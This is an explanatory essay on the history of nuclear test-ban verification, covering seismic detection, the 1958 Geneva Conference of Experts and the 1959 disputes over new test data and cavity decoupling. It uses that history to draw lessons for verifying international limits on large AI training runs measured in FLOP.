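# Nuclear test-ban verification talks and the verification of AI compute agreements

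## What has to be verified: nuclear tests and AI training runs

A nuclear test ban is an agreement between states not to set off nuclear explosions, and verification means finding out whether they keep it. Public pressure for a ban dates from 1954, when BRAVO, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, exploded with more than twice the expected force and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Formal talks began in 1958. The hardest technical question concerned underground explosions, because rock can trap the radioactive debris, leaving mainly ground vibrations to detect from far away.

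Scientists and diplomats had to share the work of designing test-ban verification. Scientists could estimate the smallest explosion a network of instruments would detect, but governments had to decide which explosions were too small to worry about. This arrangement broke down more than once, and disputes over what instruments could show helped keep underground tests out of the first treaty's ban. In the 2020s, researchers who want governments to limit the largest AI computations have returned to this history, because a limit that nobody can check gives each side a reason to suspect the other. How did scientists and diplomats divide the work, where did the division fail, and what does the failure teach anyone who wants a checkable limit on AI computing?

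The partial ban of 1963 forbade nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The threshold treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons (kt), where one kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The comprehensive treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, but it has never entered into force because 44 specific states must ratify it first, and some of them have not ratified it.

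### How seismologists notice an underground explosion

An underground explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock about equally in every direction, producing seismic waves. The fastest are P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path as sound does in air. They pass through the Earth's deep interior and reach instruments thousands of kilometres away. S-waves are slower and shear the rock sideways, while surface waves spread along the ground.

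Modern seismometers, the instruments that record these waves, can detect very small motions. Their sensitivity is limited in practice by noise, the constant trembling that wind, ocean waves and road traffic cause. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, includes a recording of a Soviet test of only 0.25 kt, made in July 1985 by a group of instruments in Norway, 3,800 kilometres away. The signal was about thirty times as strong as the noise.

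From the size of the recorded wave, corrected for distance, seismologists calculate a seismic magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit more means ground motion ten times as large. A treaty such as that of 1974 limits yield, however, which is the energy of the explosion, and getting from magnitude to yield takes a formula fitted to past explosions of known size. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives it in this form:

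m = A + B log Y

Here m is the magnitude measured from waves that pass through the Earth's interior, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base ten. B is 0.75 for most past tests above about 1 kt. A depends on the rock. It is 4.45 for the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, where old, cold rock carries the waves well, and 4.05 for Nevada, where hot rock far below the surface absorbs part of their energy. A magnitude of 5.0 therefore corresponds to about 5 kt in Kazakhstan and about 18 kt in Nevada. The formulas vary a little. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), in which a seismologist and a US defence official recount the early talks, cites an older formula for Nevada that gives about 22 kt. An analyst who applied the Nevada constants to a Soviet test in Kazakhstan would make a much larger error, overstating the yield more than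 threefold, and might accuse a state that had kept within its limit.

Earthquakes produce the same kinds of waves as explosions, and seismologists document more than 600 earthquakes a day. The National Research Council estimates that about 21 seismic events a day worldwide are above magnitude 4, and the number grows roughly tenfold for each one-unit drop in magnitude. Mining companies also set off several million tons of chemical explosives a year. So a negotiator who wants the network to detect explosions with a tenth of the ground motion needs people and methods to sort roughly ten times as many events.

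### Detection, location and identification

Detection means noticing that an event has happened. Analysts have to work out which signals at different stations came from the same source, and a good station may record tens or hundreds of signals a day. They then locate the source by searching for the place, depth and time that best fit when the waves arrived at each station. The Office of Technology Assessment counts location as part of detection, but the National Research Council separates them, which seems wiser because a location can be badly wrong even when the detection is not in doubt.

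In December 1961, the United States exploded a 3 kt device called GNOME in a salt formation in New Mexico. Stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded it. Richards and Zavales recount that analysts estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, but it was actually about 350 metres. No one can drill to 130 kilometres, so the estimate would have made the explosion look like an earthquake. The error arose because seismic waves cross the Earth's crust at different speeds in different regions, and the analysts did not yet have corrections for that region.

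Identification means establishing what kind of event occurred. Most cases are simple. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, more than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep for an explosion or in a place where a nuclear test was implausible. For the rest, analysts compare the types of wave. An earthquake happens when two blocks of crust slip past each other, which produces strong S-waves and surface waves. In a set of Nevada records that Richards and Zavales reproduce, surface waves from earthquakes were on average more than six times as large as those from explosions of the same body-wave magnitude. Seismologists developed this method too late for it to influence the 1963 treaty. It also does not readily distinguish a nuclear test from a large chemical blast in a quarry, because both push on the rock in much the same way.

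When a network misses a test or misclassifies it as an earthquake, the state that conducted it gains weapons knowledge that rivals who obey the ban do not. How much this matters depends on the test, since a weapon designer may learn little from one very small explosion. After a false alarm, governments may accuse an innocent state or send inspectors to look at an earthquake, and after enough false alarms they stop taking them seriously. Analysts can reduce the risk of either error by changing how much evidence they require before calling an event suspicious, but with the same instruments this increases the risk of the other. About 210 seismic events above magnitude 3 occur each day, so a method that misjudged one percent of them as suspicious would flag more than 750 a year.

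Limits on yield also produce false alarms. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kt, depending on the method. The same methods gave estimates above 150 kt for about as many American tests. Neither result proved cheating, because every measurement has random error, and about half of the tests fired at exactly 150 kt will have estimates slightly above the limit.

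### Training runs and the case for counting FLOP

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists largely of a huge set of adjustable numbers, and training sets their values. Software passes text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This whole computation is called a training run, and for the largest models it can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. The chips are in data centres, which are buildings with large supplies of power and cooling, and fast connections let them work together on one model.

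The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gave a figure of about 10^25 FLOP for the most powerful systems of that year. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 800 years to perform that many, while ten thousand such chips would need about a month.

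Proposals single out large runs mainly because they need so much equipment. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that algorithms and data, the other ingredients of AI progress, are harder to track than chips. Anyone can copy a file in seconds, but ten thousand chips need a manufacturer, a building and a power supply. An agreement could therefore set a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, above which a developer would have to declare a training run or be barred from starting it.

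FLOP measure the computation that goes into a model, and governments would use a FLOP threshold as a rough proxy for what the model can do. As programmers find more efficient algorithms, the same ability takes fewer operations, so, as Baker notes, the parties would ideally keep updating the threshold. Wasil and colleagues concede that no single metric is perfect but defend FLOP as a relatively straightforward basis for a threshold.

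Wasil and colleagues expect an agreement to face two main kinds of violation: a forbidden data centre, and a forbidden training run inside a known data centre. Finding the data centre resembles detection in seismology, since an observer can look for the heat and electricity use of a large site. Finding the run is closer to identification, since busy chips in a known data centre may be doing permitted work. Wasil and colleagues think that measuring a site's energy use could give a reasonable approximation of its total FLOP, but they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. They sort the available methods by the cooperation they need. National technical means, an arms control term for monitoring that a state does by itself, need little or no cooperation. Inspections need the consent of the inspected state, and devices that report from the chips need an agreement that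 covers hardware makers.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no binding international limit on AI computing. The AI safety accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, and *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) found no stated consequences for companies that ignore it. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that even the executive who had proposed slower development conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

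### Who judges, and on what

Monitoring means collecting data on what a party does, through instruments, records or visits. Verification is the whole process of judging from those data whether the party keeps the agreement. Some doubt always remains, and a government has to decide whether it can accept that doubt. If it can, officials call the verification adequate.

The Office of Technology Assessment uses the example of a frozen river to explain the difference. Two parties have each promised to stay on their own bank. A technician can measure the ice and calculate how much weight it will bear. But whether the ice is thin enough to deter someone from crossing also depends on how deep the water is and what there is to gain on the far side. People who disagree about the gain will therefore disagree about whether the ice is thin enough, even if they have the same measurements.

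A comprehensive ban cannot be verified completely, since some explosions will always be too small for any seismic network to identify with confidence. The Office of Technology Assessment held that such a ban could still count as adequately verifiable if its advantages outweighed whatever a cheater might gain from tests that small. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article in *Science* from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, similarly concludes that even extensive networks inside a country cannot guarantee the identification of every explosion, and that how much risk each nation accepts will be a political and military judgment. The agreement is surprising because Livermore's director had urged the Senate to reject even the partial ban of 1963.

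Evaluating what instruments can do and deciding whether that is good enough are jobs for different people, but in 1958 one committee did both. Early that year the White House asked a committee under the physicist Hans Bethe to study whether monitoring a test ban was technically feasible. The committee had data from a single underground nuclear test, and its members included no diplomats or political scientists. It still concluded that a ban would carry small risks for the United States and large political advantages. Richards and Zavales see a lasting problem in the way a technical evaluation turns into a ruling on a political question. Opponents of a ban quickly exploited this weakness.

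Politics also affected the technical argument. Van der Vink and Paine, in the journal *Science & Global Security*, describe how opponents of a test ban in the 1980s misrepresented the uncertainties of American monitoring and presented them as a fatal flaw of seismic methods. Van der Vink was himself involved in the debate, having directed the congressional study of 1988. Experts sometimes got the numbers wrong, too. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist told Congress to expect 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that nobody could distinguish from a 5 kt explosion. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the figure had turned out to be approximately zero.

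### Baker's comparison

Baker made an early systematic attempt to draw lessons from nuclear verification for AI treaties, and found no previous research that had examined this part of the analogy closely. The work, mostly done under contract with OpenAI's policy research team, compares agreements to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, agreements between Washington and Moscow to limit their own arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system that states put into wide use has had no known major failure. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Iraq, for example, came close to a nuclear weapon by 1991 while the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, was visiting the sites Iraq had declared.

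Baker concludes from this record that, if two preparations came first, most of the foreseeable difficulties in verifying rules for very large training runs would be of a kind that states have already managed with nuclear weapons. This assumes that states would check compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. Engineers would first have to develop ways of checking chips that are secure, protect the owner's secrets and are acceptably priced. Governments would also have to set up an initial system early, even if it had gaps, with enough legal authority to close them quickly once they wanted to. Baker calls these preparations "tall orders".

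The clean record of the strongest verification systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because very few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under them. Baker's account of how states negotiated verification also relies mainly on the talks over the Agency's inspections. It gives much less space to the test-ban talks, in which scientists had to agree on what their instruments could show before any system existed.

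## The 1958 Conference of Experts

The proposal that scientists should study monitoring before diplomats negotiated a ban came up in 1957 at the London talks of a United Nations disarmament subcommittee. Accounts of the Soviet response differ. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviet delegation accepted a British suggestion for technical working groups. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history that draws on interviews with many participants, report that the delegation refused such talks until governments had agreed on the length and conditions of a ban. They cite the record of the session, and their version fits better with what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote the following spring.

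By then Washington was on the defensive. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. President Eisenhower replied on 8 April with the old proposal for a meeting of experts. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, apparently drafted the letter and thought a Soviet acceptance very unlikely. Khrushchev objected on 22 April that experts could contribute nothing until governments had reached agreement, and that studying controls would only cause delay. Eisenhower tried again on 28 April, calling technical studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Khrushchev agreed on 9 May, to the surprise of most officials in Washington.

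The two governments read Eisenhower's phrase differently. Soviet officials took the studies as a formality on the way to a treaty that was now certain, while American officials thought the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The letter gave some support to the Soviet reading. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* quotes its next lines, in which Eisenhower explained that once the practical questions were settled, a political agreement could take effect soon after ratification. But he had also written that the studies would not prejudice either side's position. The State Department had sent the letter without consulting the Department of Defense or the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, and according to Jacobson and Stein, nobody had worked out what the United States would do if Khrushchev accepted. The governments never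 settled the point, and when the conference opened, Moscow still held that agreement among the experts would commit everyone to stop testing, while Washington disagreed.

### The Bethe panel

The Americans based their preparation largely on the work of Hans Bethe's panel, which had reported in early April. Its eleven members came from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the president's circle of science advisers. None of them was a seismologist, although the panel could consult seismologists.

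Richards and Zavales write that the panel's plan for 24 stations in the Soviet Union, backed by mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to 1 or 2 kt. The declassified report to the National Security Council describes a larger network, with about 70 stations across the Soviet Union and China. The technical appendices, which Lay (1958) circulated with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, put the number of seismic stations at 43. The panel expected about 2,500 earth shocks a year in the two countries with signals as strong as those of a 1 kt explosion. Even with this network, analysts could identify only some 88 percent of them as earthquakes, and inspectors would have to investigate the remaining 300. About 35 events a year would remain if governments considered only signals equivalent to 5 kt or more.

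Opponents of a ban complained that the panel had ruled on political questions and had ignored deliberate evasion. The declassified papers weaken both complaints. James Killian, the president's science adviser, wrote when he forwarded the report that the group had excluded the question of whether testing should stop. The members recorded that they could not agree whether a ban would be a net military advantage. Richards and Zavales attribute a favourable verdict on a ban to the panel, but it may have come from the President's Science Advisory Committee, which concluded later in April that the United States could risk a halt once it had completed its planned tests. Still, the panel did make a political judgment when it called its network "adequate for safeguarding" an agreement.

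Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory and the best-known opponent of a ban, made the complaint about evasion, but one of the appendices, by Bethe and Harold Brown of Livermore, is about concealment. They considered decoupling, or exploding a device in a large underground cavity so that it sends out weaker seismic waves. They thought it might make a 10 kt explosion look like a 1 kt explosion, but expected it to be much harder with larger explosions. Three months later in Geneva, according to Jacobson and Stein, Bethe presented a paper meant to prove that decoupling would not weaken the waves significantly. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and the subject came up again in 1959.

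Half of the panel's report dealt with detection, but when Bethe presented it to the National Security Council, the members spent about forty minutes on the military balance and about five on whether anyone could detect a violation.

### One explosion in Nevada

Both the panel and the conference relied on a single underground test, Rainier, in which the United States exploded a 1.7 kt device in Nevada on 19 September 1957. Engineers placed the device in soft volcanic rock, about 240 metres from the nearest point on the surface, to find out whether a test could be free of fallout. They prepared the test quickly, with few instruments, and did not design it to study detection.

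The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that the seismic signals could be detected only up to 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, the distance to a station in Alaska. The Alaska record is weaker evidence than the distance suggests, because the commission had announced the test in advance and the station's staff knew when to look. Over 24 hours, their instrument recorded many other signals of about the same size.

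The experts had to predict the signals from larger and smaller tests using data from a single explosion, Rainier. In the appendix that Lay circulated, Brown and Bethe explained why this was difficult. Measurements of quarry blasts suggested that ground motion grew as the 1.2 power of the yield, while theory suggested the square root. A 20 kt explosion would produce a signal about nineteen times as strong as Rainier's by the first rule, but only about three and a half times as strong by the second. The constant B in the formula relating magnitude to yield would be 1.2 or 0.5, and seismologists later adopted a value between the two. Brown and Bethe also expected a stronger signal from hard rock than from Nevada's soft rock, and a weaker one from loose material, but nobody had tested a nuclear device in either. They asked for more underground explosions to settle the matter.

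Other specialists were just as uncertain. In June 1958 a Senate subcommittee published replies from 35 seismologists, geophysicists and geologists. Some thought underground explosions were detectable, while others thought there was too little evidence to generalize. Public estimates of the number of stations needed inside the Soviet Union started at ten, but Frank Press, a leading seismologist, thought even a hundred might miss some explosions of 2 kt or more. The specialists disagreed partly because the government had not decided how small an explosion the network had to detect.

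### The delegations

The conference met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with experts from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other. American officials chose their three delegates partly for their views on a ban. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the chairman, was considered neutral. The physicist Robert Bacher was mildly in favour, and Ernest Lawrence, who headed the laboratory that included Livermore, was against, though he fell ill and went home during the conference. The balance of views suggests that officials expected the delegates' personal judgment to matter. Yet Dulles told reporters that the experts would work on a purely technical matter and said, "I do not anticipate that there will be any need for political guidance."

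The State Department sent three fairly junior advisers. Moscow made Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat who later led the Soviet side in the treaty negotiations, a full member of its delegation. The other members were scientists, including the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov, who led the delegation. Tsarapkin did not speak in the formal sessions, but according to Jacobson and Stein, the other participants could see that he was deciding much of the Eastern position, so his government had presumably approved any offer Fedorov made. Fisk did not have such backing. His instructions were to analyse methods and outline possible systems, and they did not specify which risks the United States would accept.

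### Agreement on the easier methods

After two days of argument over whether success would oblige the parties to stop testing, the Soviet delegation accepted a technical agenda. The experts then discussed the detection methods in turn: sound waves in air and water, radioactive debris, seismic waves, and the radio pulse from an explosion above ground.

Evidence from real tests changed the Soviet scientists' position on how far away a microphone could pick up an explosion in the air. Herbert Scoville, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, had sat on Bethe's panel and took part in the conference. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* (1959), he recalls that the Soviet scientists first presented theoretical calculations. Three Western scientists then worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the true distances were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted their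 draft with small changes. Scoville also describes a longer dispute over aircraft. Western experts wanted to collect debris from the air, which was faster and more reliable than waiting for it to reach the ground. Soviet experts said ground collection was enough, evidently because their government feared spying. After several weeks they agreed to flights over national territory, provided that the country concerned supplied the aircraft, fixed the route in advance and took foreign observers on board.

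But neither side would describe its own detection system, which limited what the experts could learn from each other. To support an argument, Fedorov once said that the Soviet Union had detected 32 explosions in that summer's American series in the Pacific, although Washington had announced only 14. The Americans had attempted 32, but two had failed. Jacobson and Stein report that the Western side concluded the number must have come from a source other than the methods under discussion, possibly intercepted American communications.

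### Three designs for a network

Underground explosions were the hardest to identify. To distinguish them from earthquakes, the Western experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward, so the first P-wave should lift the ground at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should drop first at some stations. A clear initial drop at any station therefore shows that the event was an earthquake. The experts agreed that if at least five stations around an event recorded a clear first motion, analysts could rule out about 90 percent of earthquakes as possible explosions. The remaining earthquakes would still look suspicious, as would any real explosion.

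Fedorov immediately proposed a network. The Western side first responded with a study by Brown and another young physicist, Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working largely for the US Air Force. On 5 August William Penney, the senior British scientist, presented a third design.

| Design | Control posts on land | Basis for spacing the posts | Underground events identified |
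|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | Range of sound waves in air | By a Western estimate, 5% at 1 kt, 50% at 5 kt and 90% at 20 kt |
| Brown and Latter | About 650 | Clear first motion at five posts | 90% at 1 kt |
| Penney | 160 to 170, plus about 10 ships | Clear first motion at five posts | 90% at 5 kt, a small percentage at 1 kt |

The Soviet plan needed few posts because it relied on existing earthquake stations to detect underground tests. Western experts objected that many of these stations were poorly equipped, and that a government planning to cheat could falsify the records of stations staffed by its own people.

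The other two designs used the same method but differed in the threshold, the smallest explosion that the network had to identify reliably. The first motion from a weaker explosion is weaker and disappears into the background noise at a shorter distance, so posts must be closer together for five of them to record it clearly. Penney's network had roughly a quarter as many posts as Brown and Latter's, so neighbouring posts covering the same area would be about twice as far apart. He proposed about ten seismometers per post. Waves from a distant event reach all of them almost together and add up, while local noise partly cancels. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about the square root of the number of seismometers, or roughly threefold for ten. The extra instruments could make up for only part of the greater distance between posts.

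Raising the threshold also narrowed the scientific disagreement. For 1 kt, the two sides' figures differed by about 550 posts. Scoville reports that for 5 kt the Soviet method gave 130 posts and the Western method 160 to 170, and that the Soviet delegation accepted the Western number shortly before the conference ended. By his count, this meant 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff.

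Nobody in Washington had chosen the 5 kt threshold. Fisk repeatedly asked whether Penney's system would be an acceptable risk for the United States but could not get an answer. He had also suggested that the report describe the strengths and limits of all three designs so that governments could choose among them, but Fedorov would accept only a report with one design. On 11 August, after unrecorded informal meetings, the two sides agreed to recommend a system based on Penney's. The experts thereby decided the size below which explosions could escape reliable identification, a question that Dulles's instructions had assumed would not arise.

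### What the report left open

The experts concluded in their report that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, within the limits they described. The system would probably detect explosions of 1 kt in the air or the open ocean. Underground, 20 to 100 events a year with signals equivalent to about 5 kt would be indistinguishable from explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, the low figure was the Soviet estimate and the high one the American. The experts discussed several methods for detecting explosions at very high altitude but recommended none, because they had no measurements to rely on.

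Seismic records alone could not prove a violation, because a government could always claim that an explosion had been an earthquake. Proof required radioactive debris from underground, and finding it would be slow. The records would locate an event to within about five miles (eight kilometres), leaving some 200 square kilometres to search. The debris from the Rainier test lay in a shell only about 17 metres in radius, and investigators needed more than two months to find any of it, even though they knew exactly where the device had exploded.

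Much depended on who could order an on-site inspection. Bacher had proposed that any unexplained signal above a fixed size should trigger one automatically. The Soviet side wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The experts wrote that when an event remained unidentified and suspicious, the international control organ "can send an inspection group to the site". That organ did not yet exist, and the experts did not say how its members would vote. A Western reader could therefore take the sentence to mean that every such event was open to inspection, while a government with a veto could accept the same wording and still block every inspection on its territory.

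The Western experts themselves kept other questions out of the report. Fedorov suggested that one or two foreign controllers at each post would be enough, and wanted to specify where the first posts should go, but the Western experts refused to discuss either point because it was political. The experts gave the number of posts for each continent but not for each country. Dulles had wanted the network to cover mainland China, whose government Washington did not recognise, so the American experts had instructions to ask for a "worldwide" system without naming China.

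### Two verdicts on the conference

Scoville thought the conference a success. Many of the American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban it could evade by testing in secret, but he found that every Western colleague he discussed this with had changed his mind. As evidence, he cited Soviet concessions on aircraft, the number of posts and the principle of inspection, each of which gave up some secrecy. He also argued that a government planning to cheat would hardly have pressed for a network sensitive to 1 kt, as the Soviet side had. This last argument is weaker than the others, since the Soviet experts also maintained that about 100 posts could be enough. The concession he valued most was on inspection, and the veto could deprive it of any practical effect.

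Scoville argued that no violator could feel safe if inspectors visited the unexplained events above 5 kt and a random selection of smaller ones, so the network did not have to catch everything. This was a reasonable case for the system as a deterrent. It did not depend on a precise count of earthquakes, but inspectors had to be able to reach the locations the signals indicated.

Teller and other critics considered the conference a Soviet propaganda victory. They held that the experts had played down the limits of the system and had not discussed evasion. The charge about evasion was exaggerated, since Brown, Latter and a Defense Department scientist had all raised ways of hiding or disguising a test, though the final report mentions these only in passing. Some evidence also suggests that the experts bargained over the science itself. Scoville writes that the Soviet delegation accepted the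 Western conclusions on seismic waves, but Jacobson and Stein compared the first American presentation with the final text and found the text considerably more optimistic. The text was consistent with the Rainier data, but those data came from a single explosion, and many different estimates would have fit them.

The experts' method of combining different instruments and their reasoning linking threshold to network size were sound, and a treaty could have used them. Their numbers were provisional, but carried more authority than the evidence justified because the two blocs had agreed on them. On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on the report and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. For the next three years, negotiators treated a network of 170 to 180 posts on land and sea as their fixed starting point. The experts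 had written that each detection method would probably improve with time, but they seem to have made no provision for learning that they had been too optimistic. New underground tests that October led American scientists to conclude that they had been.

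## The 1959 dispute over seismic data and muffled explosions

In the weeks before treaty negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, the United States hurried through a series of tests in Nevada called Hardtack II. Two of its eight underground explosions, Logan (5 kt, 16 October) and Blanca (19 kt, 30 October), gave seismologists their best data since Rainier. These figures come from Jacobson and Stein and from Richards and Zavales, and the calculations below use them. Barth counts seven underground explosions and puts Blanca at 22 kt, but these differences would not change any of the arguments.

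### What the new tests showed

Seismologists had originally put Rainier's magnitude at 4.25 by averaging the readings of seven stations. The average left out three stations at similar distances that had recorded nothing. Those three stations and seven temporary ones all recorded Logan and Blanca, which were stronger. Across all seventeen stations, Blanca averaged magnitude 4.8 and Logan 4.4. The seven stations that had recorded Rainier averaged 5.0 for Blanca and 4.6 for Logan. Signals from Nevada evidently reached those seven more strongly than elsewhere, so an average over them alone was too high. American seismologists lowered Rainier's magnitude to 4.06, which means ground motion about a third weaker than they had thought.

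If explosions send out weaker signals, more earthquakes look like an explosion of a given yield. The tests also cast doubt on first motion, the main way the experts recognised earthquakes. In 1958 the experts had assumed that analysts could read the direction of the first movement if it was twice as strong as the background noise. The Hardtack records suggested it had to be three times as strong. Otherwise noise could hide the first upward movement of an explosion, and an analyst who saw only the downward swing that followed would mistake the explosion for an earthquake.

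In their working paper for Geneva, the Americans doubled the estimated number of earthquakes equivalent to a given yield and raised the number of unidentified ones by "a factor of 10 or more". The experts had expected first motion to rule out about 90 percent of earthquakes. With twice as many earthquakes and ten times as many unidentified, it would rule out only about half. For signals equivalent to 5 kt or more, the estimated number of unidentified events rose from 20–100 a year to 200–1,000.

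These large conclusions rested on a small correction. A magnitude in this range could be wrong by 0.4 either way, twice the change to Rainier's magnitude, and all three explosions had taken place in the same volcanic rock at one site. When American scientists first briefed the Western ambassadors in Geneva in late November, they considered the change within experimental error. The president's Science Advisory Committee then reviewed and approved the figures, but some members later felt it had acted too hastily.

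### Presenting the data in Geneva

On 30 December, officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the White House met to decide what to do. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk told them that the new data were more reliable than Rainier's, but that further tests might move the estimates in either direction. He added that the network's ability to detect explosions had hardly changed, but its ability to identify them had fallen. A working group of seismologists thought that what the experts had written about 5 kt explosions now applied to explosions of about 20 kt.

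The officials had several options. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to ban only atmospheric tests for the time being. The Science Advisory Committee's paper also described a better-equipped network, a different pattern of inspections, and a treaty that would permit small underground tests. The officials chose none of these. They agreed that Ambassador James Wadsworth would give the data to the Soviet delegation on 5 January 1959 and propose that a group of experts study them. Washington would then publish the results without drawing conclusions. They had some reason to hurry because a few journalists already knew.

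Jacobson and Stein criticise the decision to hand over the data without a plan for dealing with them, though they doubt that the agencies could have agreed on a reasonable plan. Eisenhower also insisted on telling the truth, and the data would not have stayed secret for long because many of the seismograms were public. Wadsworth had predicted that the Soviet side would be suspicious at first but would probably accept the data as accurate. He later wrote that the data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

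Semyon Tsarapkin, now the chief Soviet negotiator, refused to reopen the 1958 report. He argued that negotiators needed a fixed basis and that the report was the one both sides had accepted. New information would always turn up, he said, and the control organisation could deal with it once the treaty was in force. He also correctly predicted that scientific progress would make monitoring easier, though he did not discuss the technical evidence. But leaving the matter to the control organisation offered the West little, because at the end of January Moscow listed decisions, including the dispatch of inspectors, that would require the agreement of all three nuclear powers.

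The data also meant that Moscow would face more inspections. In December the Western delegations had proposed inspecting every unidentified event equivalent to 5 kt or more, and a fifth of the smaller ones. Under that rule, ten times as many unidentified events above 5 kt meant ten times as many inspections of them. American officials had expected the prospect of more inspections to make the Soviet side eager to study the problem, but Tsarapkin accused them of having produced the data to justify the inspections.

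Two Soviet scientists answered in *Pravda* on 20 January. They correctly said that the change in Rainier's magnitude was within experimental error and that the American seismographs did not meet the experts' specifications, but no permanent station anywhere had seismographs that did. They were wrong to dismiss Blanca's signal on the grounds that the explosion had burst through the surface and lost energy. The ground caved in several seconds after the explosion, when the seismic waves had already left.

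In April Eisenhower fell back on a smaller treaty, offering Khrushchev a ban on tests in the atmosphere up to an altitude of 50 kilometres while the two sides worked on the problems of underground and space tests. Khrushchev rejected the offer and insisted that every kind of test could be policed.

### The Berkner panel

At the end of December James Killian had also appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner, head of the research organisation Associated Universities. Its fourteen members, among them Hans Bethe, Frank Press and the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney, were to find out whether better equipment could restore the network's performance without more staffed posts. In their March 1959 report, they estimated that 1,500 earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more would go unidentified worldwide each year. They thought improvements that were already possible would reduce this to 300. For earthquakes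 equivalent to 20 kt or more, the figures were 60 and 15.

The panel suggested installing 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, which would roughly triple the signal-to-noise ratio, and using evidence besides first motion. It also proposed unstaffed stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones, which it thought could identify 98 percent of events equivalent to 1 kt. For the longer term, it recommended seismometers in deep boreholes, computer analysis of the recorded waves, modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing stations, and a programme of chemical and nuclear explosions to test the theory.

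The research would cost about $53 million over two years. Until then, the US government had spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. Officials accepted the plan, and Barth reports that in the early 1960s the Department of Defense increased funding for the field more than thirtyfold. Under a programme called Vela, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey set up about 125 standardised stations, most of them abroad. Their records of ordinary earthquakes later helped geologists establish that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates.

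### The big hole

After the 1958 conference, Edward Teller asked scientists at Livermore and RAND how a clever violator might evade the proposed network. They considered exploding a bomb inside a mountain, in a porous container like an eggshell, or in one that expanded like a lung. None of these seemed practical. Shortly before the Science Advisory Committee visited Livermore in January 1959, the RAND physicist Albert Latter returned to an idea that Bethe had dismissed in Geneva, exploding the bomb in a large cavity. Latter found that Bethe's calculations did not apply if the cavity was big enough.

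A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a cavity, the hot gas can expand before it reaches the wall, so it presses on the rock with much less force. If the pressure is low enough, the rock remains elastic, giving slightly and springing back, and the waves are far weaker. According to Latter's theory, muffling a 10 kt bomb at a depth of 900 metres required a spherical hole 110 metres across, with a volume of about 700,000 cubic metres. The pressure depends on the energy released per cubic metre, so a bomb twice as powerful needs roughly twice the volume at the same depth.

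Latter calculated that such a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, or about 2.5 units of magnitude. The formula American seismologists used in 1959 gives a magnitude of 4.65 for a 10 kt explosion in solid rock. If a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of ten, the explosion would look like a 1 kt explosion, with a magnitude of 3.65. A factor of 300 would reduce the magnitude to about 2.2, far below anything the proposed network could identify.

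The Berkner panel heard Latter's estimate that decoupling could reduce the signal by a factor of 300, and Bethe suggested that the true factor might be 700. But in its published findings the panel wrote only that the reduction could be "by a factor of ten or more". Richards and Zavales read this as a less pessimistic conclusion than Latter's. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed several of the scientists, call it so understated as to be grossly misleading, although they suggest that the panel may have been cautious because nobody had tested the theory. Jacobson and Stein's account fits better with what the members had heard.

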